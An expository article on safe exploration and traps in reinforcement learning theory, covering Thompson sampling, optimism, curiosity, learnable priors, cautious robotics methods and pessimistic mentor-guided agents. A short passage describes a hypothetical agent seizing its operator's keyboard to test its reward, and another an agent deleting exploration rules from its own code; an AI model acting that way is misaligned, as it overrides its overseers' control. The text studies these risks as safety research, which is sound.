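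When chance is involved, observations may make a hypothesis very unlikely without ruling it out. Sunehag and Hutter therefore drop a hypothesis once the probability it gave to the history falls below z times the highest probability that any hypothesis gave it. With 11 hypotheses and z = 0.001, the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever dropping the true one. This rule does not protect the agent from the lever, because heaven is a look-alike that gives the history before the pull the same probability as the true world does, so the agent cannot drop heaven without also dropping the truth.

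The argument fails for infinite classes. Suppose that for every n there is a world in which the first n − 1 pulls of the lever each waste a step and the nth leads to heaven. If the lever never works, each failure eliminates one of these worlds but leaves another in which the next pull leads to heaven. The optimist therefore pulls forever and earns nothing, although it could have earned 0.5 from the button.

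### Information as a reason to pull

Curious agents explore in order to learn. The usual measure of what an agent learns is its information gain, which compares its weights after an observation with its weights before. If h is the earlier history and h′ the later one, the gain is

Σ w(ν | h′) · log₂ [w(ν | h′) / w(ν | h)],

where the sum runs over all hypotheses ν. If the lever leads to heaven, the weight of that hypothesis rises from 0.01 to 1, a gain of 6.64 bits. If it leads to hell, the weight of the hell hypothesis rises from 0.99 to 1, a gain of 0.0145 bits. The expected gain from a pull is

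0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Reward counts in this calculation only as another observation that helps distinguish the hypotheses. If the lever were instead 99 per cent likely to lead to heaven, the expected information gain would still be 0.08 bits, but hell would be the more informative outcome because it would be less likely.

A knowledge-seeking agent maximises some such quantity and ignores reward altogether. Leike describes two kinds. An information-seeking agent maximises expected information gain. If it already knows everything about the button, it pulls the lever at once, since only the lever can give it new information. An entropy-seeking agent maximises how unpredictable its observations are, so noise easily distracts it. Suppose each press of the button lights a lamp red or green at random. The entropy-seeking agent counts every press as a full bit and may keep pressing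 the button forever instead of pulling the lever, although the colours carry no information about which world it is in.

An information-seeking agent with a long horizon might put off pulling the lever until it had studied everything else, because a trap that ended all observation would also end learning. But the delay would not last if the prior has finite entropy, since there is then only a finite amount to learn, and the 0.08 bits from the lever remain available until the agent pulls it.

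BayesExp, Lattimore's combination of AIXI with an information-seeking agent, explores for its whole effective horizon when the information it could expect to gain in that time exceeds a threshold that shrinks towards zero. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal step. If the threshold at step t is 1/t bits, the agent pulls the lever at step 13. If the probability of heaven is instead one in a million, the expected gain is about 0.00002 bits and the agent pulls the lever at around step 47,000.

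Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is the randomised agent that Cohen and colleagues built in 2019 to meet the strong standard of asymptotic optimality. It considers "expeditions" of every length m, each a plan for learning as much as possible in m steps. At each step, the probability that it takes the next action of a given expedition is

min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain},

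where η is a constant. With η = 1 and the gain measured in bits, one-step expeditions alone give the lever an 8 per cent chance at every step, and a 95 per cent chance within 36 steps.

Inq decides at each step whether to continue an expedition, because being locked into long expeditions would keep lowering its value. Its probability of exploring tends to zero as it runs out of things to learn. In the example, the expected information gain from the lever stays at 0.08 bits until the agent pulls it, so the agent cannot stop exploring before then.

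Curiosity can also lead an agent into traps that Thompson sampling and optimism avoid. Suppose the lever leads either to hell or to a reward of 0.4 forever, with equal probability. Pulling the lever isn't the best policy under either hypothesis, so neither a Thompson sampler nor an optimist ever pulls it. An information-seeking agent has a reason to pull it, because it would gain one bit of information. Leike and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as the more reward-oriented method, since it explores only by following policies that are best under some hypothesis.

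### Random exploration

The simplest method picks an action at random with some fixed probability, whatever the agent believes, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. If the agent explores on 1 per cent of steps and has two actions, it pulls the lever with a probability of 0.5 per cent at each step, even if it is certain that the lever leads to hell. It is 95 per cent likely to have pulled the lever within about 600 steps.

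Random exploration rarely finds anything that takes a long series of unpromising actions to reach. If heaven required 20 pulls of the lever in a row, an agent that expected nothing from the lever would have about a 1 in 10^46 chance of making them on any given attempt. A trap at the end of such a series would be equally hard to reach, but a trap that takes a single action would not be.

### Why these methods work when mistakes can be repaired

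Now suppose that a failed pull loses the agent one step of reward instead of all future reward. The optimist loses 0.5 units of reward, drops the heaven hypothesis and goes back to the button. A Thompson sampler may lose up to a whole period of reward, because it keeps to the hypothesis it has drawn until the period ends, but it never draws that hypothesis again. A curious agent has nothing left to learn from the lever. Only the random explorer keeps pulling it, losing an average of 0.0025 units of reward per step.

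Each wrong guess therefore does limited harm, and most of these agents learn from the failure and don't repeat it. An agent that lands in hell also learns that the heaven hypothesis was false, but it can no longer use that knowledge.

Leike and colleagues make the distinction precise with a recoverability condition. It compares an agent that has followed the best policy from the start with one that has followed any other policy until step t and then switches to the best one. A world is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from step t onward tends to zero as t grows. In such a world, Thompson sampling's average regret per step also tends to zero. A lever that leads to hell violates the condition, because an agent that pulls it remains 0.5 behind forever.

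A world in which the agent can always walk back to where it was may still fail the condition if the discount factor is constant. The agent's horizon then never grows, so a detour of fixed length always takes up the same share of its future. If the horizon grows over time, that share shrinks towards zero.

None of the main optimality proofs for these methods requires recoverability, since asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with what it can still achieve:

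| Method | Proof | Gap to the best attainable value | Worlds covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Leike and colleagues | Its expected size tends to 0 | Any countable class, such as all computable worlds |
| Optimism | Sunehag and Hutter | Reaches 0 in deterministic worlds; otherwise falls below any tolerance with high probability | Finite classes, and some infinite ones, such as MDPs with a fixed number of states |
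| BayesExp | Lattimore | Its average over time tends to 0 | Countable classes, if the horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Inq | Cohen and colleagues | Tends to 0 with probability 1 | All computable worlds, if the horizon stays bounded |
| Random exploration | Kim and Lee | Eventually stays within a chosen tolerance | Classes for which the agent's possible predictors include the correct one |

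Error bounds like the optimist's give little assurance against ruin. Sunehag and Hutter prove that, for a deterministic class and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's value is more than 0.05 below the best still attainable on at most about 300 steps per hypothesis. An agent that pulls a lever leading to hell easily satisfies this bound, because only the first pull counts as a mistake.

Thompson sampling does not meet the strong standard, so the lemma that agents meeting it must try everything does not directly apply. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Thompson sampling keeps trying for a prize in case it has become available since the last attempt. The attempts become rarer but never stop, and during each one the agent's value is at least 0.045 below optimal if its discount factor is 0.9. Thompson sampling still pulls the lever in the example above, because its chance of doing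 so never falls below 1 per cent per period. Leike and colleagues warn that asymptotic optimality makes an agent investigate every trap in case it hides something valuable.

### Why designers still use them

One reason is that exact Bayes-optimal planning usually takes much more computation. The agent must work out how every possible series of observations would change its weights and what it would do next. With two actions and two possible observations per step, a 20-step plan involves about a trillion histories. A Thompson sampler plans for one hypothesis at a time, which is much easier if the hypothesis is a small MDP. Leike calls Bayesian approaches "often prohibitively expensive to compute" and Thompson sampling "easy to implement". Bayes-optimal planning is easier in slot-machine problems, where John Gittins showed in 1979 that an agent can find the optimal choice by calculating one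 number for each machine separately.

This advantage shrinks when the class contains all computable worlds. Inq is not computable for that class, and Cohen and colleagues state that no computable policy, randomised or not, can meet the strong standard for it. Inq would be computable for many smaller classes. In MDPs, random exploration and Thompson sampling are already enough for asymptotic optimality.

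The other reason is that a Bayes-optimal agent may never correct a bad prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the world. Such an agent can treat its own departure from a policy as evidence that it lives in a low-reward universe, which gives dogmatic beliefs another way to persist. The paper suggests adapting Thompson sampling to these agents.

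Kim and Lee recommend adding random exploration to Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that learns to predict its own behaviour and picks the action with the highest predicted value. For their own agent, they also propose studying knowledge-seeking exploration as a more sophisticated alternative. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that Self-AIXI can explore by seeking empowerment, roughly its influence over what it will observe, without losing AIXI's optimality in the limit. That argument relies on an earlier proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, and Kim and Lee consider some of the proof's assumptions unjustified. Even if the proof holds, an agent that eventually behaves like AIXI can still pull the lever while exploring.

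Meulemans and colleagues recommend active exploration but acknowledge that it "often leads to unsafe behavior" because of its randomness and could incapacitate the agent. They regard how to overcome dogmatic beliefs while exploring safely as an open problem.

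## Can an agent learn where the traps are without falling into one?

An agent that uses Thompson sampling, optimism or curiosity learns what the lever does by pulling it. Sometimes an agent can instead learn this by reading a warning label or testing a smaller lever of the same make. Whether it can do so depends on its prior, and Vanessa Kosoy has tried to specify which priors allow it.

### Learnable and unlearnable priors

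Bayesian regret averages an agent's regret over its prior, comparing the agent in each world with the best policy for that world:

Σ w(ν) · [V*(ν) − V(π in ν)],

where V*(ν) is the highest value that any policy attains in world ν from the first step. A prior is learnable if Bayesian regret can tend to 0 as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The agent may use a different policy for each γ.

Suppose the button gives 0.6 and the lever is equally likely to lead to heaven or to waste one step. An agent that pulls the lever once loses nothing if it leads to heaven and 0.6 × (1 − γ) if it wastes a step. Its Bayesian regret is therefore 0.3 × (1 − γ), which shrinks to zero as the agent becomes more patient, so this prior is learnable. If the lever leads to hell instead of wasting a step, an agent that pulls it immediately has a Bayesian regret of 0.3, and one that never pulls it has a regret of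 0.2. Delaying or randomising the pull can't bring the regret below 0.2, so this prior is unlearnable.

Under any prior, even an unlearnable one, the Bayes-optimal agent has the lowest possible Bayesian regret. Here, that agent presses the button forever. But making it more patient does not reduce the 0.2 it loses by not knowing which world it is in.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once entered, forces regret to grow in proportion to time. A safe action is one that gives up no long-run value. A disaster that no policy could avoid, possibly including the heat death of the universe, is not a trap under this definition, because the agent loses nothing compared with the best policy.

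Kosoy claims that a prior containing traps is in general unlearnable. Two worlds that swap the consequences of two actions, as in Heaven or Hell, are enough to make it so, and a universal prior includes such a pair for any two actions. AIXI therefore satisfies no regret bound over all computable worlds, as Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy argues that an algorithm counts as a reasonable reinforcement learner only if its Bayesian regret vanishes for some natural prior. The real world has traps, such as cliffs people can jump off, so a realistic prior has to contain traps and still be learnable.

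### How dividing up uncertainty creates a trap

Whether a prior contains a trap also depends on how we divide it into hypotheses. In Kosoy's example, action A leads to heaven with a probability of 70 per cent and action B with a probability of 50 per cent, and both otherwise lead to hell. The agent should choose A whether these probabilities reflect chance or its own ignorance, but its regret depends on which they reflect.

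If this is a single random world, no policy has a value above 0.7. Action A achieves 0.7, so its regret is 0 and the world contains no trap.

Now suppose both outcomes were fixed in advance, independently of each other. There are then four possible deterministic worlds: both actions lead to heaven (35 per cent probability), only A does (35 per cent), only B does (15 per cent), or neither does (15 per cent). An agent that knew its world would reach heaven 85 per cent of the time. Choosing A has a Bayesian regret of 0.15, however patient the agent is, because A is a trap in the world where only B leads to heaven. The prior is now unlearnable, although the agent expects the same observations and takes the same action as before.

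Kosoy gives a more realistic version in a comment on Alex Appel's essay *Musings on Exploration*. Suppose that quantum events look random but follow a deeper theory that would make them predictable. A strategy that is optimal for an agent that knows only quantum mechanics could look suicidal to one that knows the deeper theory. Kosoy concludes that designers probably cannot build an agent that is almost certain to handle every trap, but they can aim for one that acts optimally according to their own beliefs.

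### When safe observation reveals the danger

Some priors that contain traps are learnable, because the agent can study its surroundings in a way that it knows is safe and that is sure to reveal the danger. Suppose the lever has a gauge that shows green if the lever leads to heaven and red if it leads to hell. The agent forgoes one step of reward to read the gauge. If it reads the gauge first and pulls the lever only on green, its Bayesian regret is 0.8 × (1 − γ), or 0.008 when γ is 0.99.

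This works perfectly only if the agent is certain that the gauge is accurate. If the agent gives a weight of one in a thousand to worlds where the gauge shows the wrong colour, its Bayesian regret never falls below 0.0005. The prior is then unlearnable in the strict sense, although the agent loses very little. A universal prior always includes such worlds. The danger to the agent depends on the prior's weights, so we can't judge it just from knowing that the prior is unlearnable.

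Kosoy's "expanding safety envelope" extends the idea of the gauge to a series of discoveries. For each state, each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe if that hypothesis is true. The list may omit some safe actions, but it must include one that is optimal for a sufficiently patient agent.

The agent starts by choosing at random among the actions that appear on every hypothesis's list. If it reaches a state with no such action, the method fails. Otherwise, it eventually settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting, learns how its permitted actions work there, and discards the hypotheses that predicted something else. More actions may then appear on all the remaining lists. The agent adds these to its permitted actions and repeats the process.

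Suppose a room has a button, a gauge and two levers, and the agent has three hypotheses:

| | Gauge | Left lever | Right lever | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | Green | Raises the button's reward to 0.8 and lights a blue lamp | Heaven | All four |
| Hypothesis 2 | Green | Raises the button's reward to 0.8, no lamp | Hell | Button, gauge, left lever |
| Hypothesis 3 | Red | Hell | Hell | Button, gauge |

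At first, only the button and the gauge are safe under all three hypotheses, so the agent uses those. If the gauge is red, hypothesis 3 is true and pressing the button is the best policy. If the gauge is green, hypothesis 3 is false and the left lever is also safe, so the agent pulls it and looks at the lamp. If the lamp turns blue, hypothesis 1 is true and the agent can pull the right lever to reach heaven. If the lamp stays dark, the agent presses the button for 0.8 and leaves the right lever alone. In all three worlds, the agent finds the best policy without taking a risk.

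Without the gauge, the agent could never rule out hypothesis 3 and would press the button forever. If the class also included a world that looks like hypothesis 1 but where the right lever leads to hell, that lever would never make the safe list. If the class contains all computable worlds, the method fails on the first step, because for every action, even pressing the button, some world makes that action fatal and a different one wonderful, so no action appears on every list.

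The method suggests a rule that Kosoy offers in place of the usual optimism of reinforcement learning. The agent should be optimistic where it loses little by resolving its uncertainty, and pessimistic where it could lose a lot. For example, it would try a lever if a failed pull wasted only one step, but not if a failed pull could lose it everything. This differs from maximising expected reward, because an agent that is 99.9 per cent sure a lever leads to heaven, and otherwise expects hell, would leave it alone under Kosoy's rule, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent would pull it. Kosoy presents the rule as an approximation that may be good enough.

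Kosoy would also apply it to "quasi-traps", mistakes that the agent can repair, but only slowly. Regret bounds for worlds without traps usually depend on the worst possible mistake, even if a sensible agent would never make it. An agent that avoided quasi-traps might have a much better bound.

### How hard the calculation is

An agent that could compute the exact Bayes-optimal policy would not need such rules. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy states that with traps, even approximating this policy is NP-hard, and that a small number of deterministic hypotheses is enough to make it so. Nobody has found an algorithm for any NP-hard problem that stays reasonably fast as the problem grows. For trap-free MDPs with few states, by contrast, an agent can approach Bayes-optimality in polynomial time.

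Kosoy also states that checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard, so a designer may be unable to tell whether safe observation would reveal every trap. Checking whether the expanding safety envelope succeeds is much easier, because the work grows only polynomially with the number of states and hypotheses, but the method fails for some learnable priors.

The method may fail for a whole prior but still succeed for part of it. Kosoy asks whether an algorithm could find the most probable set of hypotheses for which the method works, and suspects that only an approximate answer is feasible. An agent that relied on such a set might enter a trap if the true hypothesis lay outside it. Kosoy would want the agent to notice its mistake and avoid further traps.

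### Exploring only where there is a way back

Robotics researchers have built agents that explore cautiously. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) restrict an agent to "δ-safe" policies, under which an agent recalled at a random moment could return to its starting point with probability at least δ.

The agent needs one plan for returning that works under all of its hypotheses. Suppose the way back is on the left in half of the possible worlds and on the right in the other half. Every world has a way back, but an agent that sets out without knowing which side that route is on may never return.

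Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Their proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true. They build a map on which the way home passes through every clause in turn, and the agent can cross a clause only through a true statement. The agent considers every combination of true and false statements equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when some combination satisfies the formula. A method that could always decide quickly whether the agent has that chance could therefore also decide quickly whether the formula can be satisfied. Because the exact problem is hard, their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can check quickly. It plans with the average of the agent's hypotheses and subtracts a penalty for uncertain transitions, so it sometimes rejects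 plans that are safe.

They tested the algorithm in a simulation of a rover on 2 square kilometres of Martian terrain. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5, so craters were traps. An ordinary explorer soon got stuck in one and reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units. The cautious explorer reduced its uncertainty by 7,680 units with δ set to 0.98, and by 35,975 with δ at 0.70. Caution helped the rover learn because a rover stuck in a crater discovers little more. But requiring a guaranteed return, with δ at 1, made exploration impossible.

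In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) use measurements of safe places to judge whether nearby places are safe. They model safety with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, usually smooth ones, that gives an estimate and a margin of error at every point. Suppose the agent is confident that its present position is at least 5 units above the danger threshold, and that safety changes by at most 2 units per metre. Then it can infer that everywhere within 2.5 metres is safe. The agent moves to a safe place where a measurement could extend this area, provided it can get there and back through safe places.

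The SafeMDP algorithm explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable part of a simulated Martian landscape. The alternatives tested got stuck, attempted a dangerous move or explored much less. The experiment used a narrower margin of error than the one in SafeMDP's safety theorem. The theorem's margin would have made the rover more cautious.

Later methods relax some of these assumptions. SafeMDP requires every move to go exactly as planned, but *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows random movement. In 80 simulated trials where a robot's moves went as intended only 35 per cent of the time, the paper's method always reached the goal without violating the safety limit. An earlier method that ignored the randomness succeeded in 35 per cent of trials and violated the limit in the rest.

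*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) drops the assumption that the agent knows how its actions move it. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) also drop this assumption in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method draws many possible models of the system and accepts only policies that are safe in all of them. With enough samples, at least one model is very likely to be close to the real system. They also tested a version on a real remote-controlled race car, using neural networks that their theorem does not cover. The car improved on its initial policy and stayed within its safety limit.

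| Method | What the designer must supply | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | A prior over how actions work | A return home with probability at least δ, according to that prior |
| Turchetta and colleagues | Exact knowledge of how actions move the agent, a smooth safety function, a safe starting area | With high probability, no unsafe states and full exploration of the safely reachable area |
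| *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* | A set of possible dynamics and a safe starting area | With high probability, constant safety and as much exploration as safety allows |
| Shinde and colleagues | The probabilities of each move's results, a smooth safety function, a safe starting area | A limit on the probability of a safety violation |
| Vignola and colleagues | A model within a known distance of the truth, and one policy that is safe for every system within that distance | With high probability, an acceptable expected cost in every episode and a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach safely |

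Each method needs some link between what the agent has seen and what it has not. Moldovan and Abbeel note that safe exploration usually requires correlated beliefs, so that the agent can learn about an action before trying it. Turchetta and colleagues say that safety is impossible without prior knowledge, for example if the safety function can change abruptly. Look-alike hypotheses allow such changes, because they agree on what the agent has seen but disagree about what an untried action will do.

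The guarantees also do not cover everything the agent might want. If the best valley lies beyond a ridge that the rover cannot cross safely, the rover never finds it, and the guarantees still hold. Vignola and colleagues limit the expected cost of each episode, which is weaker than ensuring that the agent never enters a trap, and they assume that someone resets the system between episodes.

### Does knowing physics make testing unnecessary?

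People rarely explore as these theories require. They can learn that jumping off a cliff is dangerous from shorter falls and a little physics. In *Musings on Exploration*, Appel uses this point to argue against "exploration steps", rules that make an agent occasionally take an action it would otherwise almost certainly avoid. If an agent keeps taking such actions forever in a world that contains traps, catastrophe is guaranteed. Appel's examples of these actions include launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits.

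Appel thinks an agent should explore only when it expects the action to be reversible and the information to make up for whatever it loses by exploring, as AIXI does. An agent with exploration steps would probably remove them from its own code, because it would expect to do better without them. A commenter doubted this, because an agent that recognised the steps as useful would have a reason to keep them.

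According to Appel, an agent that has learned how the world works can usually find evidence of a trap without falling into it. Small nuclear tests in uninhabited areas show what a full arsenal would do, and experiments at lower energies may show whether a particle accelerator could make the vacuum collapse. Appel expects look-alike hypotheses, which such tests can't rule out, to have too little prior weight to cause much trouble.

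Kosoy replied that safe evidence does not always exist. For example, physicists could study vacuum collapse only by risking one. Safe evidence also cannot rule out hypotheses that predict accurately until a critical decision. Appel also concedes that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI permanently avoid a harmless action, and proposes that the agent consult a person early on.

A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, responded to Cohen and colleagues' theorem by defending a similar kind of exploration, which the reviewer called "model-based exploration." Once an agent has a model it can trust, it can explore things it is uncertain about, as long as it is confident they will do no permanent harm. The reviewer, for example, tries unfamiliar foods without knowing whether they will taste good, but is quite sure they are not poisonous. The reviewer agreed with Cohen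 and colleagues that an agent could avoid every violation from the start only with help from someone who already knew how to avoid them.

The food example depends on knowledge that somebody acquired earlier, perhaps by being poisoned. In an online discussion, Kosoy suggested that humanity has avoided traps partly through luck. The scientists who first experimented with electricity and chemical reactions did not know enough physics to rule out destroying the world. They survived because it is hard for a small group to ruin everything. Another participant replied that people also avoid traps by thinking, and cited the international response to chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which required more knowledge than any individual could have discovered in one lifetime.

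The same participant listed features of our world that make dangers predictable. Physical laws are the same everywhere, most effects stay local and fade, and small systems often behave like large ones. Kosoy proposed analytic functions as a mathematical counterpart. They are so regular that knowing one exactly in a small region determines it everywhere. Computer programs can be less regular, because an "if" clause can change their behaviour without warning. An agent that assumed its world was analytic could therefore infer what lies beyond a cliff edge, but an agent that allows for every computable world cannot.

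### Priors narrowed by hand

An agent can explore safely if its prior leaves out worlds with sudden switches, but the real world may contain such switches. A buried landmine, for example, does nothing until something sets it off. Shinde and colleagues can include landmines among a robot's hazards because they assume a sensor whose danger reading rises as the robot approaches.

A wrong assumption can remove the protection without any warning. The agent that stood 5 units above the threshold assumed safety changed by at most 2 units per metre. If it can change by 6, the ground may become deadly after 83 centimetres, well inside the 2.5 metres the agent treats as safe. Turchetta and colleagues had to tune their assumptions about the Martian terrain to get both safety and useful exploration. Designers without a map of the terrain cannot check their tuning this way.

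Some narrowing of the prior is unavoidable, because no real agent can compute with all computable worlds. Kosoy points out that a practical prior usually contains only worlds that are feasible to simulate, so designers can no longer assume that it includes the true one. Learning theorists call this the nonrealizable setting, and they understand it well for prediction but much less well for agents that act. Omitting only the hell hypotheses would increase the danger, since an agent that assigns no probability to permanent harm has less reason to be cautious.

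Designers can use their knowledge of physics to lower the weight of a strange hypothesis without removing it. Suppose the agent's physics implies that a lever gives 0.7 forever and the button gives 0.6, but the agent gives a weight of one in a million to a look-alike world in which the lever leads to hell. A Bayes-optimal agent pulls the lever, because it expects to gain about 0.1 and the look-alike lowers that by less than a millionth. It accepts a risk of ruin that is one in a million by its own estimate. A designer who instead narrows the prior risks leaving out the truth. The failure probabilities in the safe-exploration theorems do not include that risk, because the theorems hold only if the designer's assumptions are correct.

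## Does planning for the worst case keep the agent out of traps?

A designer can leave the prior broad and change the decision rule instead. The pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter described in 2020 considers a set of its most probable hypotheses and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. They proved an upper bound on the probability that this agent will ever be the first to cause a given event, even if nobody gives it a list of dangers.

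### How the pessimistic agent chooses

The designer sets a number β between 0 and 1, and a higher β makes the agent more pessimistic. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight, from highest to lowest.
2. It adds them to a set in that order until their combined weight exceeds β.
3. It finds the lowest value that each policy has under any hypothesis in the set.
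4. It follows the policy whose lowest value is highest. If the lowest value is zero for every policy, it asks a mentor to choose the action.

The agent also consults the mentor at random when it suspects the mentor would earn much more. The design reverses Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, which plans for the best case.

Suppose the button gives a reward of 0.6. The agent puts 90 per cent of its weight on the true model, in which the lever gives 0.7 forever, 6 per cent on a copy in which the lever leads to hell, and 4 per cent on a copy in which it leads to heaven. If β is 0.95, the true model's weight falls short of β, so the agent adds the hell copy to the set, which brings the total to 0.96. Across the models in the set, pulling the lever is worth 0 at worst and pressing the button is worth 0.6, so the agent presses the button.

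With β at 0.85, the set contains only the true model, and the agent pulls the lever for 0.7. A Bayes-optimal agent would also pull it, because pulling has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.67.

The agent ranks hypotheses by probability, not by how bad they are. If the two copies swapped weights, an agent with β at 0.95 would stop adding hypotheses after the heaven copy and pull the lever. A hypothesis is certain to enter the set only if β exceeds 1 minus its weight, which for a hell copy with a weight of 4 per cent is 0.96.

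### Why the agent respects precedent

Let E be any event that a program can recognise from the history and the next action, within the limits on time and memory that define the hypothesis class. Let w be the prior weight of the true model μ. The class also contains a look-alike of μ in which E leads to hell. Let c be its prior weight as a fraction of μ's. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with a probability of at least

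1 − (1 − β) / (c·w),

either E never happens or the mentor chooses the action that first causes it.

Until E happens, the look-alike's weight stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's weight. While the look-alike's weight is above 1 − β, all the other hypotheses together weigh less than β, so the agent cannot fill its set without the look-alike. Any policy that would cause E immediately has zero value under the look-alike, so its lowest value is zero. The agent follows a policy whose lowest value is above zero if there is one, and otherwise asks the mentor. The agent itself does not cause E in either case.

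This reasoning fails only if the true model's weight falls from its starting value w to (1 − β)/c or below. The probability of that is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), the ratio of the threshold to the starting weight.

The bound demands extreme pessimism. If describing E adds 20 bits to the true model, c is 2^(−20). With w at 0.5, keeping the risk to 1 per cent requires

1 − β = 0.01 × 2^(−20) × 0.5 ≈ 4.8 × 10^(−9),

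or about 5 in a billion. For an event that takes 40 bits, it is about 5 in a quadrillion.

A universal prior would also initially give the true model a weight far below 0.5. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act for a long time, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. This can raise w but does not change c.

However, a single 1 per cent risk covers all events whose descriptions add 20 bits or fewer, because the proof fails only if the true model loses too much weight. The designer does not need to know which of these events would be disasters.

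Cohen and Hutter also give an informal example of a dangerous experiment that pessimism would prevent. An agent may be unsure whether its reward is the number an operator types on a keyboard or the operator's actual satisfaction. Seizing the keyboard would settle the question, and a Bayes-optimal agent might find the test worthwhile. A pessimistic agent with both hypotheses in its set would not try it, because seizing the keyboard has little value if the reward is the operator's satisfaction.

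### A broad prior as the source of caution

The proof works only if the class contains the look-alike. If the class contained only the true model and the heaven copy, the agent would pull the lever whatever the value of β. A broad class therefore protects this agent, although it endangers an asymptotically optimal one.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* gets similar caution from an agent that maximises expected reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows rewards as low as −L, for some large L. Suppose the agent expects 0.7 from the lever and 0.6 from the button, and gives a weight of one in a million to a copy in which the lever leads to a reward of −L forever. If L is 1 million, that copy lowers the lever's expected value by about 1, to −0.3, and the agent stays with the button. Any L above roughly 100,000 is enough.

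This agent hands control to a mentor whenever its best expected value falls to −1 or below. The paper proves that it will never cause an event E before a mentor does if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises E and C is a fixed constant. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required. Unlike the 2020 bound, the result leaves no residual probability of failure and does not depend on the true world's prior weight. It still relies on what the paper calls an "open-minded" prior, which can never rule out that a new event will trigger the worst reward.

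### Gaps in the guarantee

If the class leaves out the true world, w is zero and the 2020 bound guarantees nothing. A class broad enough to avoid this problem makes the calculation intractable. Cohen and Hutter's approximate algorithm looks ahead until later rewards can hardly matter. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, that takes 459 steps. Even with two actions and two possible results per step, the agent would have to consider about 10^276 histories. Cohen and Hutter concede that their agent is tractable only for very simple classes, and the agent with golden handcuffs is not computable.

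The theorem also protects only against events that have never happened before. Once the mentor has caused an event E, the agent can rule out the hypothesis that E leads straight to hell. Some protection remains, because "E happens a second time" is also unprecedented and takes only slightly longer to describe. In the golden handcuffs design, a larger L makes the agent wait for more precedents. But if a mentor regularly tells small lies, neither theorem will keep the agent from telling them too.

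A mentor may also finish something the agent started. In another of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so an observer who suspects a slight bias will eventually become 99 per cent sure that the coin is not fair.

That moment is an unprecedented event, so the theorem applies to it. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably not make the choice that finally convinces the observer, which leaves the mentor to make it with an ordinary flip. Similarly, a mentor who would never start down a dangerous path might take control near the end of one. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* lists this as a question for further study, since each mentor inherits the results of others' earlier actions.

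### Refused opportunities and paralysis

The pessimistic agent avoids a lever that leads to heaven for the same reason it avoids one that leads to hell. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* acknowledges this drawback in its own design. The agent will not bring about an outcome that requires more skill than any mentor has, however beneficial that outcome would be.

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent could still outperform people. An agent with β at 0.99 should exploit patterns that are more than 99 per cent likely to be real, and people often overlook such patterns. But this agent has no safety guarantee for the 20-bit event above, since (1 − β)/(c·w) is then about 21,000, which makes the bound meaningless. To get the guarantee, the agent would have to ignore any pattern with more than about 5 chances in a billion of being a coincidence.

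Worst-case planning can rule out harmless tests as well as dangerous ones. Suppose the lever again has a reliable gauge that costs one step of reward to read, and the agent considers heaven and hell equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.99, reading the gauge and then acting on it has an expected value of

0.99 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.792,

so a Bayes-optimal agent reads it. In the worst case, though, the gauge shows hell and the agent has wasted a step, which makes reading it worth 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. The button is worth 0.6, so the pessimistic agent presses it instead, at this step and at every later one.

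*Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) analyses a similar example, in which an agent plans for the lower tail of the outcomes it considers possible. The agent falls into what the paper calls a "self-confirming trap", and its regret grows in proportion to time. The paper concludes that such pessimism is useful while the agent is very uncertain about serious losses, but can block informative exploration if the designer never relaxes it.

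*The Irrational Machine* (2025) shows "exploration paralysis" in a small grid world whose goal lies outside the area the agent knows. If the designer sets the penalty for uncertainty slightly too high, the agent stays in the known area and keeps replanning. The paper notes that hesitation is sensible if the unknown area contains credible threats.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent without a mentor that can either abstain for a reward of 0 or commit to an action that may gain at most 1 but has no limit on its loss. If everything the agent encounters is far from its past experience, it cannot explore safely, and its average regret cannot shrink to zero.

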